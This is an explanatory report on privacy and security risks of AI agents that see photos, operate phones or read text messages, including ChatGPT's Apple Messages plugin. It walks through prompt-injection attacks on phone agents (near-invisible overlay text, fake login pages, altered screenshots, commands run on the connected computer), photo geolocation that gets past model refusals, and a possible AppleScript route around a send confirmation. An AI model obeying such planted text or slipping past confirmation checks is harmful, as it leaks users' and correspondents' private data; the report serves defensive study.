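People can't check and retake live video before sharing it, as they can with a photo. A phone propped up in a kitchen may show mail, a box of medicine, a laptop screen and a child walking past. Printed text in view can also contain instructions to the agent, much as text on a screen can.

Models can also combine minor details in a picture to infer a person's routines, relationships or workplace, as Jin, Li and Sun (2026) point out in *VeilLens*. One of their examples is a photo of two people at a picnic whose posture and closeness suggest that they know each other well.

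Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, distinguish two risks. The first is that a photo of a recognisable person reveals where that person was at one moment. The second is that a photo of a home can expose everyone who lives there, even if nobody is in the picture, and it remains useful to a stalker until the residents move. A selfie taken at the front door carries both risks.

Reflections can also reveal a place that the camera isn't pointing at. In Japan, a stalker worked out the address of the singer Ena Matsuoka from reflections in her eyes in a selfie. Luo and colleagues took photos with reflections in car bodies and glass to test whether models could do something similar. Models did much worse on these than on ordinary photos, placing only 3.5% of them precisely with one guess.

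### What location adds up to

A few weeks of location data reveal much more than a single position, which may show little beyond the street someone is on. If a phone spends most nights at one address and most weekdays at another, these are probably the owner's home and workplace. A stop at the same clinic every Tuesday suggests a medical condition, and three nights elsewhere suggest an empty house. The owner's partner and children are likely to spend time at some of these places too, although they may never have agreed to be tracked.

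*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Department of Justice estimate that 2.7 million US residents aged 16 or over were stalked with technology in 2019. The estimate covers more than location tracking, but it gives an idea of how many people have a specific person to fear. Even a rough location may be enough to endanger them. For example, someone who has moved away from a violent partner may be in danger if that partner learns which town they moved to.

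California's privacy act sets a narrower limit, treating device location data as sensitive if it places a person within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres). Luo and colleagues used this distance as their test of a precise guess.

### Finding a place from a photograph

A user can turn off an agent's access to location, which is already off by default on a device paired with OpenClaw. But if the agent can see photographs, its model may still be able to work out the location from them.

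*Doxing via the Lens* was an early test of how well AI models can tell where a photo was taken. The researchers took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, including more than 100 staged scenes such as selfies near homes. They asked 13 models where each photo was taken and checked the answers against the phones' GPS records. For comparison, 268 people with little or no experience of the task also guessed, and they could search the internet.

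GPT-5's median error was 4.35 km, compared with 37.22 km for the people. It placed 17.4% of all the photos within California's 564 metres, compared with 6.0% for the people. The medians can mislead because they leave out photos for which a model gave no usable address. GPT-4o's median error was only 0.40 km, but it gave a usable address for just 13% of the photos, presumably the easier ones, while GPT-5 gave one for 78%.

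The models' refusals also gave weak protection. When the researchers asked models to reason through the visual clues first, Claude Opus 4 gave a usable address for 94% of the photos it had previously left unanswered.

The photos all came from one US state, so the results might not have held elsewhere. Later studies have largely addressed this. Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor photos from six regions of the world and removed famous landmarks and anything that stated the location directly. Their method has a model list the visual clues, then narrow the search from country to street using web searches. It costs about 17 cents a photo with Gemini 3 Flash. Jin and colleagues used 500 dashboard-camera images from 18 European cities.

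In the newest measurement, *Where or Who?* (late November 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested recent general-purpose models on 4,536 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

| Study | Photos | Who or what guessed | Median error | Close guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | California | Non-expert people | 37.22 km | 6.0% within 564 m |
| Luo and colleagues | California | GPT-5 | 4.35 km | 17.4% within 564 m |
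| Shi and colleagues | Worldwide, no landmarks | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.24 km | 25.7% within 1 km |
| Jin and colleagues | European city streets | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 40.2% within 500 m |
| Jiang and colleagues | Flickr | GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 17.2% within 1 km |
| Jiang and colleagues | Flickr | Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 24.3% within 1 km |

The rows don't form a trend because the photos differ so much. A busy street in Germany offers more clues than a beach or a garden. The Flickr photos are also public, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

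Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted to compare general models with systems built only to locate photos. The specialised systems had looked better partly because they searched collections that included other pictures by the same photographers. When the researchers removed those photographers from the collection, the leading specialised system placed 12.1% of the Flickr photos within 1 km, half as many as Gemini 3.8 Flash did. An attacker therefore has little need for a specialised system. An agent that runs on a general model like Gemini and can use a camera already has much of what it needs to locate its user.

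### Why hiding the street sign may not help

Shi and colleagues report that when Gemini 3 Flash placed a photo within 1 km, it most often used signs (69% of cases) and small pieces of street equipment (66%). Plants, climate and terrain helped it more with the general region. The decisive clue may be something the photographer never noticed. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small floor sign in Khmer script that places an otherwise unremarkable scene in Cambodia.

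Models can often fall back on other clues when such clues are blurred or removed. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), whose method is also called *GeoCloak*, removed a Tiffany & Co. shopfront from a photo of Columbus, Ohio, and the model still named Columbus. When they instead added a plaque with a misleading name, the model guessed Florida.

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Removing clues reduced the share of photos that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km from 17.0% to 10.9%. Replacing a few clues with ones that fitted a false location reduced it to 2.5%.

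These methods suit someone about to post a holiday photo, but they are awkward for an agent with a camera. The photo would have to be edited before it reached the agent's model, and the faster version of the method took 36 seconds per photo. The agent would also be working from a partly false picture. If a user asked it to read a parking sign, the edit might have changed the text the user needed. For most agents, leaving out the camera and the photo library is simpler and more reliable.

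### Metadata, network addresses and calendars

A photo's metadata may include the time and the exact coordinates where the user took it. Wu and colleagues note that major platforms and operating systems have begun to remove location metadata by default. This protects a photo once the user shares it, but an agent that reads the phone's own library may get the original file, including the coordinates if the phone doesn't remove them first. Xu and colleagues point out that a photo without location metadata still shows the street.

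The network address is harder to withhold because a website needs an address to reply to. In the Gemini attack, the phone's browser contacted the attacker's server directly. If an agent instead fetches pages from a server in a data centre, the website receives that server's address, which doesn't reveal where the user is. A developer can therefore prevent this leak without removing the agent's web access. Xu and colleagues also list other ways location can leak, including account metadata and device fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its particular combination of settings.

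Calendar entries and emails can reveal where someone will be, which GPS cannot. A stalker who reads "Dentist, 14 Mill Road, Thursday 3 pm" knows where to wait, and a flight confirmation shows when a house will be empty. In the Gemini study, the theft of meeting details received a higher risk rating (very high) than the location attack (high). An assistant that manages appointments can hardly work without the calendar, so it still has access to information about the user's movements if its developer withholds the location permission.

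## Phone agents with and without the screen

Most of what a phone displays, like the user's location, can also be found elsewhere on the phone, so withholding the screen may not keep it private. In one 2026 experiment, researchers attacked agents that look at the screen, mostly through what those agents saw. In another from the same year, agents operated Android phones without seeing the screen and scored about as well as agents that could see it. The agents without screen access could also search the phone's text messages.

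### Two ways to operate a phone

Most phone agents look at the screen, tap something and look again, much as a person does. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for agents that run on a computer connected to an Android phone. The computer gets a screenshot from the phone and may draw a numbered box around each button and text field. It sends the picture and the user's request to a model, which returns an action, such as tapping box 3 or typing "hello". The computer passes the action to the phone and takes another screenshot. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches its step limit.

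Some agents read Android's accessibility tree, either with a screenshot or instead of one. The tree is a structured description of the screen that lists each element with its text and position. A screen reader uses it to tell a blind user that there is a button labelled "Pay", and an agent can use it to choose that button by name instead of estimating where to tap. An app gets this information through accessibility access, which also lets it press the button. Zhang and colleagues note that an app with this access can receive the plain text that someone types into a password field.

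The alternative is to operate the phone with text commands. Android runs on Linux, and it accepts typed commands from a connected computer through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for app developers. Commands can list files, query databases, change settings and start apps, and the phone replies in text. (The screen-reading agents above use the same connection, but mainly to fetch screenshots and send taps.)

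*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on deleting a video called `backup_funny_zebra.mp4`. The screen-based agent took seven steps to open the file manager, work through the menus to the Movies folder, search for the video and confirm the deletion. The text-command agent took three steps, listing the folder, deleting the file and listing the folder again to check.

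### What a screenshot takes in

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to Friday. The agent's screenshot of the calendar also shows a job interview on Thursday. While the agent is working, a notification appears with the first lines of a friend's message, then another with a login code from the user's bank. If the next task is to pay a bill, the screenshots will probably include the account balance and recent payments.

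The agent needed one calendar entry and one payment form, but it had to see the whole screen to know which parts were relevant.

A single task can produce many such pictures. GUI-Owl, the best screen-based agent that Gu and colleagues ran, averaged 34.7 steps per task on the harder of their two sets of tasks, or about 35 pictures of the user's screen at one screenshot per step. In the set-up that Zhang and colleagues describe, the computer sends each screenshot to a model service. Two of the agents they studied also keep screenshots in a log to replay tasks. The friend's message may stay in that log indefinitely, though the bank's login code will expire within minutes.

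A text command can be far more selective than a screenshot. A query for Friday's appointments returns only those appointments. But a query can also return far more, since a chat window shows perhaps ten messages at a time and a message database holds all of them.

### Hidden text on the screen

An agent that reads the screen also takes in text from outsiders. The phone's owner can see some of it. *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (2025) points out that mobile apps are full of third-party components such as advertisements. Zhang and colleagues studied text that the owner can't see.

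Researchers tested five open-source frameworks for building phone agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They assumed that the user had installed a malicious app that could not alter Android or the agent's software, and then built seven attacks.

| Attack | What the malicious app does | Access it needs on the phone | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text | Lays near-invisible text over the screen | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 |
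| Hidden corners | Puts text behind the display's rounded corners or camera notch | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 |
| Fake page | Covers a real app with a copy of its login page | Accessibility access | 5 of 5 |
| Altered screenshot | Changes the picture before the agent collects it | Shared storage | 4 of 5 |
| Intercepted typing | Receives text on its way to the phone's keyboard | None | 3 of 5 |
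| Recorded typing | Reads text as the agent enters it in any app | Accessibility access | 5 of 5 |
| Commands on the computer | Gets the agent's computer to run the attacker's command | Depends on how the text gets in | 4 of 5 |

Each framework was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks. The researchers ran 20 trials of each attack, and the attacks nearly always succeeded against the frameworks they applied to.

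The faint text works because a screenshot records the exact value of every pixel, including differences too slight for a person to notice. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six models. At the faintest setting, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V each read the text in all 20 trials, Qwen3-VL-Plus in 19 and AutoGLM-Phone in 18.

These figures measure how often the models read the hidden text, not how often they would obey it. The hidden sentence was "This is a line of text", and a trial succeeded if the model reported it. The test with hidden corners likewise counted only whether the agent recognised a command. Models differ greatly in how often they act on instructions they find, as Mellafe Zuvic's test of 27 models showed, so a model that reads hidden text every time could still be hijacked much less often.

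Two other results are better evidence that an attacker could control an agent. When the researchers asked the agents to log in to WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, all five frameworks entered the login details into a fake page in every trial. The researchers also combined several attacks against AppAgent while it was sending a WeChat message. Hidden text first made the agent wait, and text in an altered screenshot then changed what it typed. The connected computer ran part of that text as a command. The command only created a small file, but it came from an app that had no access to the computer.

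That demonstration used one framework running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models may be harder to persuade. Fake login pages fool people too, though, and a better model would not necessarily recognise one, because Android gives these agents no reliable sign of which app drew the page.

All seven attacks need a malicious app on the phone, so people who install apps only from well-vetted stores face less risk. Zhang and colleagues also describe a possible extension that needs no such app, in which the attacker hides text in the colours of a picture and sends it to the user in a chat. They found that models could read text hidden this way, but many chat services compress pictures, which might erase the small colour differences that encode the text.

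The study didn't cover iPhones, where apps can't draw over one another in this way, or assistants built into a phone, such as Samsung's Bixby or ByteDance's Doubao. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025) covered phone makers' own assistants as well as independent agents and frameworks, and it identified 11 places where an attacker could interfere with them. So building the assistant into the phone doesn't remove the problem, although the weak points may differ.

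### What could protect an agent that sees the screen

Zhang and colleagues propose a separate defence for most of the attacks:

- Raising the contrast of each screenshot may make faint text visible or wash it out, though they expect this to catch only some cases.
- Checking which app is in front before and after each action can reveal a fake page.
- Sending the screenshot straight to the computer, without first saving it on the phone, leaves the malicious app no file to alter.
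- Addressing typed text only to the keyboard app stops other apps from receiving it.
- Passing the model's words to the computer strictly as data, never as part of a command, prevents the last attack entirely.

Zhang and colleagues did not test these defences as a set, but two of the frameworks already included one each. MobA sends its screenshots directly, and the attack on saved screenshots failed against it. Open-AutoGLM encodes the text that it passes to the phone, and the attack on the computer failed against it. The hidden corners are harder to deal with. An agent can mask the corners of each screenshot, but Zhang and colleagues consider this a workaround because the mismatch is in the display hardware.

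Asking the user to confirm a phone agent's risky actions would probably not be enough. The model usually decides which actions are risky based on the screen, which an attacker may have altered. If the altered screen makes a payment look like a routine step, the model may never ask the user to confirm it. It would be safer for the action itself to trigger the confirmation, whatever the screen appears to show.

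A tap is difficult to check because the same tap in the same place could open a holiday photo or approve a bank transfer, depending on what is on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues call rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes brittle for this reason. For browser agents, they point to ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that result from clicks instead of the clicks themselves, since a request shows more clearly what is about to happen. They also cite Android's permissions as a well-placed check, because a permission controls something definite, such as an app's access to a protected service.

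### The same phone without a screen

All the attacks that feed false pictures to an agent would fail if the agent never looked at the screen. Gu and colleagues studied how much an agent could still do without seeing it, although they were more interested in performance than security.

The researchers gave three coding agents, Claude Code, Terminus-2 and mini-swe-agent, text-command access to Android. These agents normally write and run software on a computer, and none had special training for phones. At each step they received only text, with no screenshots or accessibility tree. The researchers compared them with three screen-based agents on two benchmarks. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks across 20 apps. The 117 MobileWorld tasks they used are longer, and more of them involve several apps. In both benchmarks, a program determines whether the agent succeeded by checking the state of the phone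 at the end. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Agent | Model | Sees the screen | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 71.8% | 51.9% |
| mini-swe-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 70.7% | 43.6% |
| Terminus-2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | No | 63.2% | 36.2% |
| Terminus-2 | MiniMax M2.7 | No | 55.2% | 16.8% |
| GUI-Owl | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Yes | 69.3% | 43.2% |
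| MAI-UI | MAI-UI-8B | Yes | 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL-32B | Yes | 57.8% | 13.3% |

Claude Code beat GUI-Owl by about three tasks on AndroidWorld and ten on MobileWorld. Other developers have reported higher scores for screen-based agents, including 77.6% on AndroidWorld for UI-Venus-1.5 and 52.1% on MobileWorld for Seed-1.8, but Gu and colleagues could not rerun those tests.

The agents differ in their models as well as in screen access, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 is a leading commercial model, while the screen-based agents in the table use open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Opus 4.7 might have scored even higher if it could see the screen. The weakest text-command agent, which ran on MiniMax M2.7, scored lower than GUI-Owl on both benchmarks. Still, the results show that a strong model can complete most AndroidWorld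 tasks and about half of the MobileWorld tasks without seeing the screen.

The test phones also gave agents more access than an ordinary phone would. Android normally protects each app's private files, but MobileWorld's simulated phone came "pre-rooted", which removed that protection. The AndroidWorld instructions also told agents to edit such files directly when there was no better way.

In MobileWorld, the agents could even reach the servers behind apps such as Mattermost, a workplace chat service. Their instructions said that these servers typically had an administrator's route that needed no password, and recommended using it. Almost no real user could give an agent that access. Without it, the text-command agents would have solved fewer tasks, so the scores probably understate what a user would lose by giving up the screen.

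### The tasks that text commands could not do

Gu and colleagues also counted how many tasks could be done without the screen. They built a reference solution for each task from text commands, with the help of an AI agent, and three outside reviewers checked the results. They found that 103 of 116 tasks were solvable on AndroidWorld and 101 of 117 on MobileWorld. Going by their descriptions, the other 29 fall into four groups.

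| What the task required | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a photo or video | 4 | 7 | Copying out a receipt; finding the picture of a birthday cake |
| Taking a photo, or recording video or audio | 4 | 1 | Taking a selfie; making a voice recording |
| Drawing, browser games or a timer | 5 | 0 | Steering through a maze |
| Information or controls found only inside an app | 0 | 8 | Walking time in Google Maps; the total in a shopping cart |

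Of these 29 tasks, 16 needed a picture or a recording but did not inherently need the screen. A tool that opens one chosen photo could show the agent the receipt without showing it the user's notifications. A camera command like OpenClaw's could take the selfie. A developer would then have to decide separately whether to allow the photo library or the camera, each of which carries its own risks.

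The agent had to see or touch an app's screen for the remaining 13 of the 233 tasks, or about 6%. The figure would be higher on an ordinary phone with its barriers in place. It would also be higher for a user who mostly wants help with shopping and maps, because text commands could not reach some of the information in those apps.

For some requests, text commands work better than the screen. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 further tasks of this kind, such as deleting duplicate calendar events or listing the three largest categories of spending this month. The text-command agents completed 60.7% to 68.9% of them, and the screen-based agents completed 22.2% to 33.3%. The researchers chose these tasks because they are poorly suited to the screen, so the gap is weak evidence about phone use in general. But the requests are ordinary, and several would be tedious for a person to do by tapping.

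### The messages behind the screen

Six of the 45 tasks require the agent to search the user's text messages. In one, it must compare the messages with the calendar to find out who texted during yesterday's meetings. In another, it must find which contacts are still waiting for a reply. In other tasks, the agent must find which apps are allowed to use the phone's location, which have used it recently in the background, and how far the user travelled this week according to an exercise-tracking app.

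The agents in this experiment could not see the screen and had no tool labelled "messages", but they could still read messages by querying the database that stores them. On tasks that combined several apps, the text-command agents succeeded 26% to 48% of the time. Lack of access did not cause these failures, because the researchers' own text-command solutions completed all 45 tasks. More capable models will probably fail less often.

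Leaving out the screenshot tool does not keep messages private if the agent still has a general command line. The command line would reach less data on a phone with its security barriers intact, but Android shares some data, such as contacts, through a standard interface that commands can query.

Gu and colleagues banned the agents from using the screen through their instructions. They describe a technical block only for three other commands, two that copy files to or from the phone and one that gives full control of it. A connected computer can get a text description of the current screen from Android, so an agent that ignored its instructions might have obtained one. This weakness did not matter much for an experiment about performance, but a developer could not rely on such a ban for security.

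Removing screen access does help defend against hidden instructions. It would stop four of the seven attacks in the first experiment: the faint text, the hidden corners, the fake page and the altered screenshot. An agent that writes directly to a database instead of typing into apps would also avoid most of the risk from the two attacks on typing.

The seventh attack would, if anything, be easier against a text-command agent. Against a screen-based agent, the attacker had to find a way to turn typed text into a command on the computer. A text-command agent runs commands as part of its normal work, so an attacker who can influence it can skip that step.

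Outside text can still reach an agent that can't see the screen. In one of the 45 tasks, the agent finds every text message containing the word "urgent", whoever sent it, and adds each one to a to-do list. In MobileWorld, the agents also had a tool for making web requests, which would complete Willison's dangerous combination. Gu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit it.

A more cautious design would leave out the screen and the general command line and instead offer a few narrow tools, such as one that reads the calendar. Android has a similar system, App Functions, which lets authorised assistants get data from the device. According to Bayton, a website about managing Android devices, the system returns nothing from apps in a user's work profile, and an administrator can switch it off completely. But the agent can help only with tasks for which somebody has built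 a function.

### Android's new limits on accessibility access

Google tightened the rules for accessibility access in 2026, mainly because of malware. A malicious app that tricks a user into granting this access can start bank transfers, record typing, put a fake login page over a real app and give itself further permissions, according to The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026).

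Advanced Protection is a single switch that turns on Android's strictest security settings. Google introduced it in 2025 for journalists, public officials and others who expect targeted attacks. In Android 17, turning it on also limits accessibility access to verified accessibility tools, a change Lee (2026) announced for Google on 1 October in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*. The restriction had appeared in a test version months earlier, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*.

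Only screen readers, switch-based input, voice-based input and Braille programs qualify for accessibility access. The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) reports that assistants and automation tools do not, and that Android withdraws the access from any app that has it but doesn't qualify. On a phone with this restriction, OpenClaw's Android app would presumably lose its Accessibility Control feature, which reads and operates other apps.

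Some useful apps lose out too. heise online's *Android 17* gives the example of Bitwarden, a password manager that uses accessibility access to find the fields to fill in.

The rule would block two of the seven attacks as Zhang and colleagues built them, the fake page and the recorded typing, because the malicious app needed accessibility access for both. The rule alone would not stop the faint text, which uses the separate permission to draw over other apps. It also would not stop an agent that controls the phone from a connected computer, because such an agent can take screenshots through the debugging connection. On models that support it, Advanced Protection limits new USB connections to charging while the phone is locked, but a connection made before the phone locks stays open.

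People who leave Advanced Protection off still have some protection. Android stops users from granting accessibility access during a phone call, when a scammer may be telling them what to press. It also blocks accessibility access for apps from outside official stores, and it lets developers mark parts of an app as sensitive so that suspect apps can't read them. That last measure helps only where developers use it, so passwords saved in a notes app might still be readable.

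Google also appears to be preparing a separate route for apps it trusts. In July, Vargas (2026) reported in *Android's most powerful app permission* on an unfinished Android 17 permission that may let these apps control what is on the screen while the phone is locked. Google had written a clearer warning to go with it. A clear warning can help someone decide whether to grant the permission, but an agent that already has it could act while its owner isn't looking at the phone.

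Employers can also restrict automation by agents on company phones running Android 17. Bayton notes that fully managed phones allow this automation by default. As of June 2026, Google's standard management service had no setting for the restriction, so only companies with their own management app could apply it.

*Android's strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 2 December that users can now pause Advanced Protection for three hours. This should suit people who would otherwise turn it off for good because of one incompatible app. If the pause also lifts the limit on accessibility access, an assistant could read the screen again during those hours, and so could malware if the user were tricked into pausing the protection.

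## Reading and sending a user's texts: ChatGPT and Apple Messages

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI added a plugin to ChatGPT's Mac app that can read a user's text messages and send new ones through Messages, Apple's texting app. The plugin relies on accessibility access, the same kind of access Google was limiting on Android at the time. It also needs Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that lets an app read nearly all the files on the computer.

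According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the plugin can search conversations in iMessage (Apple's messaging service), SMS (the old standard for texts) and RCS (its newer replacement). It runs only on Macs with Apple processors. Users reach it through ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for general tasks, or Codex, its programming agent. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) notes that ordinary ChatGPT chats can't use it.

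MacRumors (2026) lists some of the requests OpenAI suggests, such as asking ChatGPT to find birthdays in the user's messages and add them to the calendar, or to check the calendar and text a friend a few free evenings for dinner. In the dinner example, the agent reads a private source and sends part of it to someone else. The user wants this, but the same steps would leak private information if the recipient were different.

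### Why the plugin needs three permissions

Messages keeps its history on the Mac in a database file, `chat.db`. *Permissions*, a documentation page for another texting tool, AiMessage, explains that macOS returns an error to any app that tries to open this file without Full Disk Access, regardless of the file's ordinary permissions.

ChatGPT sends texts using AppleScript, Apple's language for making one program control another. OpenClaw's iMessage connection also handles reading and sending separately, with Full Disk Access to read the database and Automation permission to send. The third permission, accessibility access, presumably covers steps that AppleScript can't handle.

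Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that, according to OpenAI, the plugin uses existing macOS permissions, not an interface Apple built for the purpose. That makes the access broad, because the Full Disk Access permission can't be limited to Messages, let alone to one conversation, and it also opens stored mail, browser data and backups.

Proton, which has a commercial interest here because it sells private email, accepts that ChatGPT doesn't automatically read or upload everything on the computer. It worries that a bug, a malicious instruction or a wrong setting could do much more damage once the app has Full Disk Access. The flaw in OpenClaw's screen recorder was a small example of how a mistake in one feature can reach unrelated files. macOS gives the permission to the ChatGPT app, not to the plugin, so someone who stops using the plugin should also turn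 off Full Disk Access.

### What reading allows and what sending allows

An agent that can read messages has access to years of private conversation. Proton says business messages may contain passwords, login codes, legal discussions and employee data. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out that ChatGPT can also analyse the whole archive, which reveals considerably more than helping with one text. For example, a summary of two years of messages about hospital visits could describe an illness, even if each message means little by itself.

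Reading a user's texts also exposes the agent to prompt injections in messages from strangers. Anthropic's iMessage plugin for Claude Code, its programming agent, addresses part of this problem. Users can list the contacts who may reach the agent, or restrict it to messages they send to themselves, and no incoming message can change those rules. The plugin still reads `chat.db` directly, so the list limits who can give the agent instructions but not which files the software can open.

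Sending messages causes different kinds of harm from reading them, and an agent can cause these harms without access to old messages. It can text the wrong person, accept an invitation the user meant to decline, or ask the user's mother for money on an attacker's behalf. The mother has good reason to trust the message because it comes from her child's account.

Take an agent that reads three private sources (mail, calendar and files) and has two channels out (email and web requests). It has 3 × 2 = 6 leak paths. The plugin's two abilities would change the count as follows:

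- reading messages only: 4 × 2 = 8
- sending messages only: 3 × 3 = 9
- both: 4 × 3 = 12

### Approving each message

By default, ChatGPT sends a text only after the user approves both the message and the recipients. This is a better check than the spoken "yes" that SafeBreach exploited in Gemini, because the user can see what will be sent and to whom. It works only if the user reads the message and recipients before approving, and it doesn't apply when ChatGPT reads the user's texts.

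The user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat". The second option stops ChatGPT from asking about that conversation, and OpenAI warns that this removes the user's final review. An attacker still couldn't redirect a message to a new number without triggering a prompt. But if the attacker is in the approved chat, an injected instruction could make the agent reply with something from the user's mail or another conversation, and the user wouldn't see the reply before it was sent. A group chat is riskier because every member receives the reply.

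To undo the approval, the user has to open Settings, go to "Computer use", select "Manage" next to Messages and remove the chat from the list. Otherwise, like OpenClaw's opt-in entries, the approval stays in place after the reason for it no longer applies.

Administrators of workplace-managed ChatGPT accounts can turn off the plugin through the existing control for Computer Use, the feature that lets ChatGPT operate other apps. Holland & Hart, a US law firm, advises law firms to govern such tools rather than treat them as a personal convenience, and to keep approval on for every message. But an administrator's setting doesn't affect a client's own Mac, where the plugin could read the client's copy of the conversation just as easily.

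### The fault in full-access tasks

Accounts of a fault in the approval step contradict each other. The OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, reports a security flaw that lets ChatGPT send messages without approval. The OECD labels that summary AI-generated.

According to OpenAI's guide to the plugin, as iClarified reports it, Messages may be unable to show the confirmation it needs before sending if a task has "Full access" or otherwise turns off approval prompts. OpenAI suggests switching the task to "Ask for approval" or "Approve for me".

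That describes a fault that blocks messages. If sending a text requires a confirmation that can't appear, the text stays unsent, and OpenAI's workaround makes sense for a user whose messages are stuck. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation from March 2026, five months before the plugin, suggests how this could happen. Full access turns off approval prompts, but some tool calls always require approval, so one rule may require a prompt that another suppresses. The OECD's summary may have confused the fault with the "always allow" option, which lets ChatGPT send without asking only if the user has chosen it.

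Full access is still a poor setting for an agent with these permissions. It removes the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and OpenAI marks the combination as "not recommended". A command on a Mac can start an AppleScript. If macOS lets that script use the permissions the user gave to ChatGPT, the agent could send a text without going through the plugin or its confirmation step. This possible way around the safeguard is separate from the fault OpenAI describes.

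### Where end-to-end encryption stops

iMessage uses end-to-end encryption. The sender's device scrambles each message so that only the recipient's devices can unscramble it, and Apple and the phone networks carry text they can't read. SMS has no such protection. More and more RCS conversations between iPhones and Android phones do, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family*.

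The recipient's Mac has to decrypt a message before anyone can read it there. Wire, which sells an encrypted messaging service, explains that ChatGPT gets the text after that point. The encryption still keeps out anyone between the two devices, but it was not designed to control other software on the recipient's computer.

OpenAI says that the plugin runs locally by default and that the desktop app stores these conversations on the Mac. However, the Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that OpenAI still processes the conversation. ChatGPT's models run on servers, so when a user asks for a summary of a thread, the thread's text has to leave the computer to reach the model.

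If the user chooses to save a ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, its message text may stay there until the user deletes it. ChatGPT may also use it in Memories, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy specialist whom Sataua interviewed, calls this a "side door" because police or hackers who can't get an encrypted conversation from Apple could look for a copy at OpenAI. His warning applies only where such a copy exists, which is not the default.

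### The people who never agreed

Walsh objects mainly on behalf of the people whose messages are in the archive. The owner of the Mac installs the plugin and approves the permissions, but nobody notifies these friends, relatives and colleagues, some of whom may have chosen iMessage for its encryption. Holland & Hart raises the same problem for lawyers, who can't control all their clients' devices, and advises them not to text about highly sensitive matters.

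The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that a contact could always screenshot a conversation, even one on the encrypted app Signal, and store it with any cloud provider. It considers this mainly a problem of trust between people, which AI makes worse. Walsh answers that sharing a screenshot breaks a friend's trust, whereas installing the plugin lets a third party into the conversation.

The screenshot reply is right that encryption never protected anyone from an indiscreet friend, but it is weaker on scale and intention. A person who takes a screenshot has usually decided to share that particular message. Someone who asks ChatGPT which conversations they missed yesterday may disclose a dozen people's messages without thinking about any of them. Searching years of texts for every mention of a divorce would take a person hours, but with the plugin it takes one request.

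OpenAI says ChatGPT builds no index of the user's messages and reads them only when a request calls for it. If the user asks about one contact, ChatGPT reads that contact's thread. This limit matters because installing the plugin doesn't give OpenAI the whole archive. But a request to summarise everyone the user talks to could cover much of it, and the correspondents have no say in what the user asks. The limit also depends on how OpenAI designs its software, since Full Disk Access would let the app read much more.

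Walsh compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of Lookout, a mobile security company, finds the word "a little too strong" because spyware takes data without the user's permission and this feature is off until the user grants access. That is a fair defence with respect to the Mac's owner, but the owner's correspondents haven't granted access. OpenAI advises users of a separate feature, which collects information from selected apps and websites, to pause collection during sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed. Users could also ask friends before searching their messages, but the plugin's approval step doesn't require it.

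### Three smaller designs

A user who wants help with texts can give ChatGPT less than the full plugin.

| Design | Messages the agent can read | What it can send by text | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plugin | The whole archive, on request | Anything the user approves, or anything at all in an "always allow" chat | Nothing |
| Drafting without sending | The whole archive, on request | Nothing | Sending from ChatGPT |
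| Pasted excerpts | Only what the user pastes | Nothing | Searching, and finding missed messages |
| No access | None | Nothing | All help with texts |

Letting the agent draft texts without sending them prevents mistaken and fraudulent texts, but it leaves the message archive exposed. In the example with 12 leak paths, 8 would remain because the agent could still send what it reads by email or web request, so the user's correspondents gain very little protection.

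Where the agent puts the draft also matters. OpenAI has published a recipe in which Computer Use reads a thread, does what the message asks and drafts a reply in the same thread, pausing before anything irreversible. An agent that can type in the reply box can probably also press the send button, so the only barrier to sending is its instruction to pause. If the agent instead writes the draft in ChatGPT's own window for the user to copy, it needs no permission to control Messages.

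Pasting excerpts into ChatGPT protects far more than giving it access to Messages, because the user decides which messages it receives. A stranger's text reaches ChatGPT only if the user includes it. The friend who wrote a pasted message still hasn't agreed to share it, but the rest of that friend's messages stay private.

However, the excerpts may stay on OpenAI's servers longer than messages read through the plugin. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, regular chats stay in the user's account until the user or a workplace's retention policy deletes them. ChatGPT also uploads any screenshot the user attaches, and the upload can start before the user sends the message, so someone who attaches the wrong screenshot may not be able to take it back in time.

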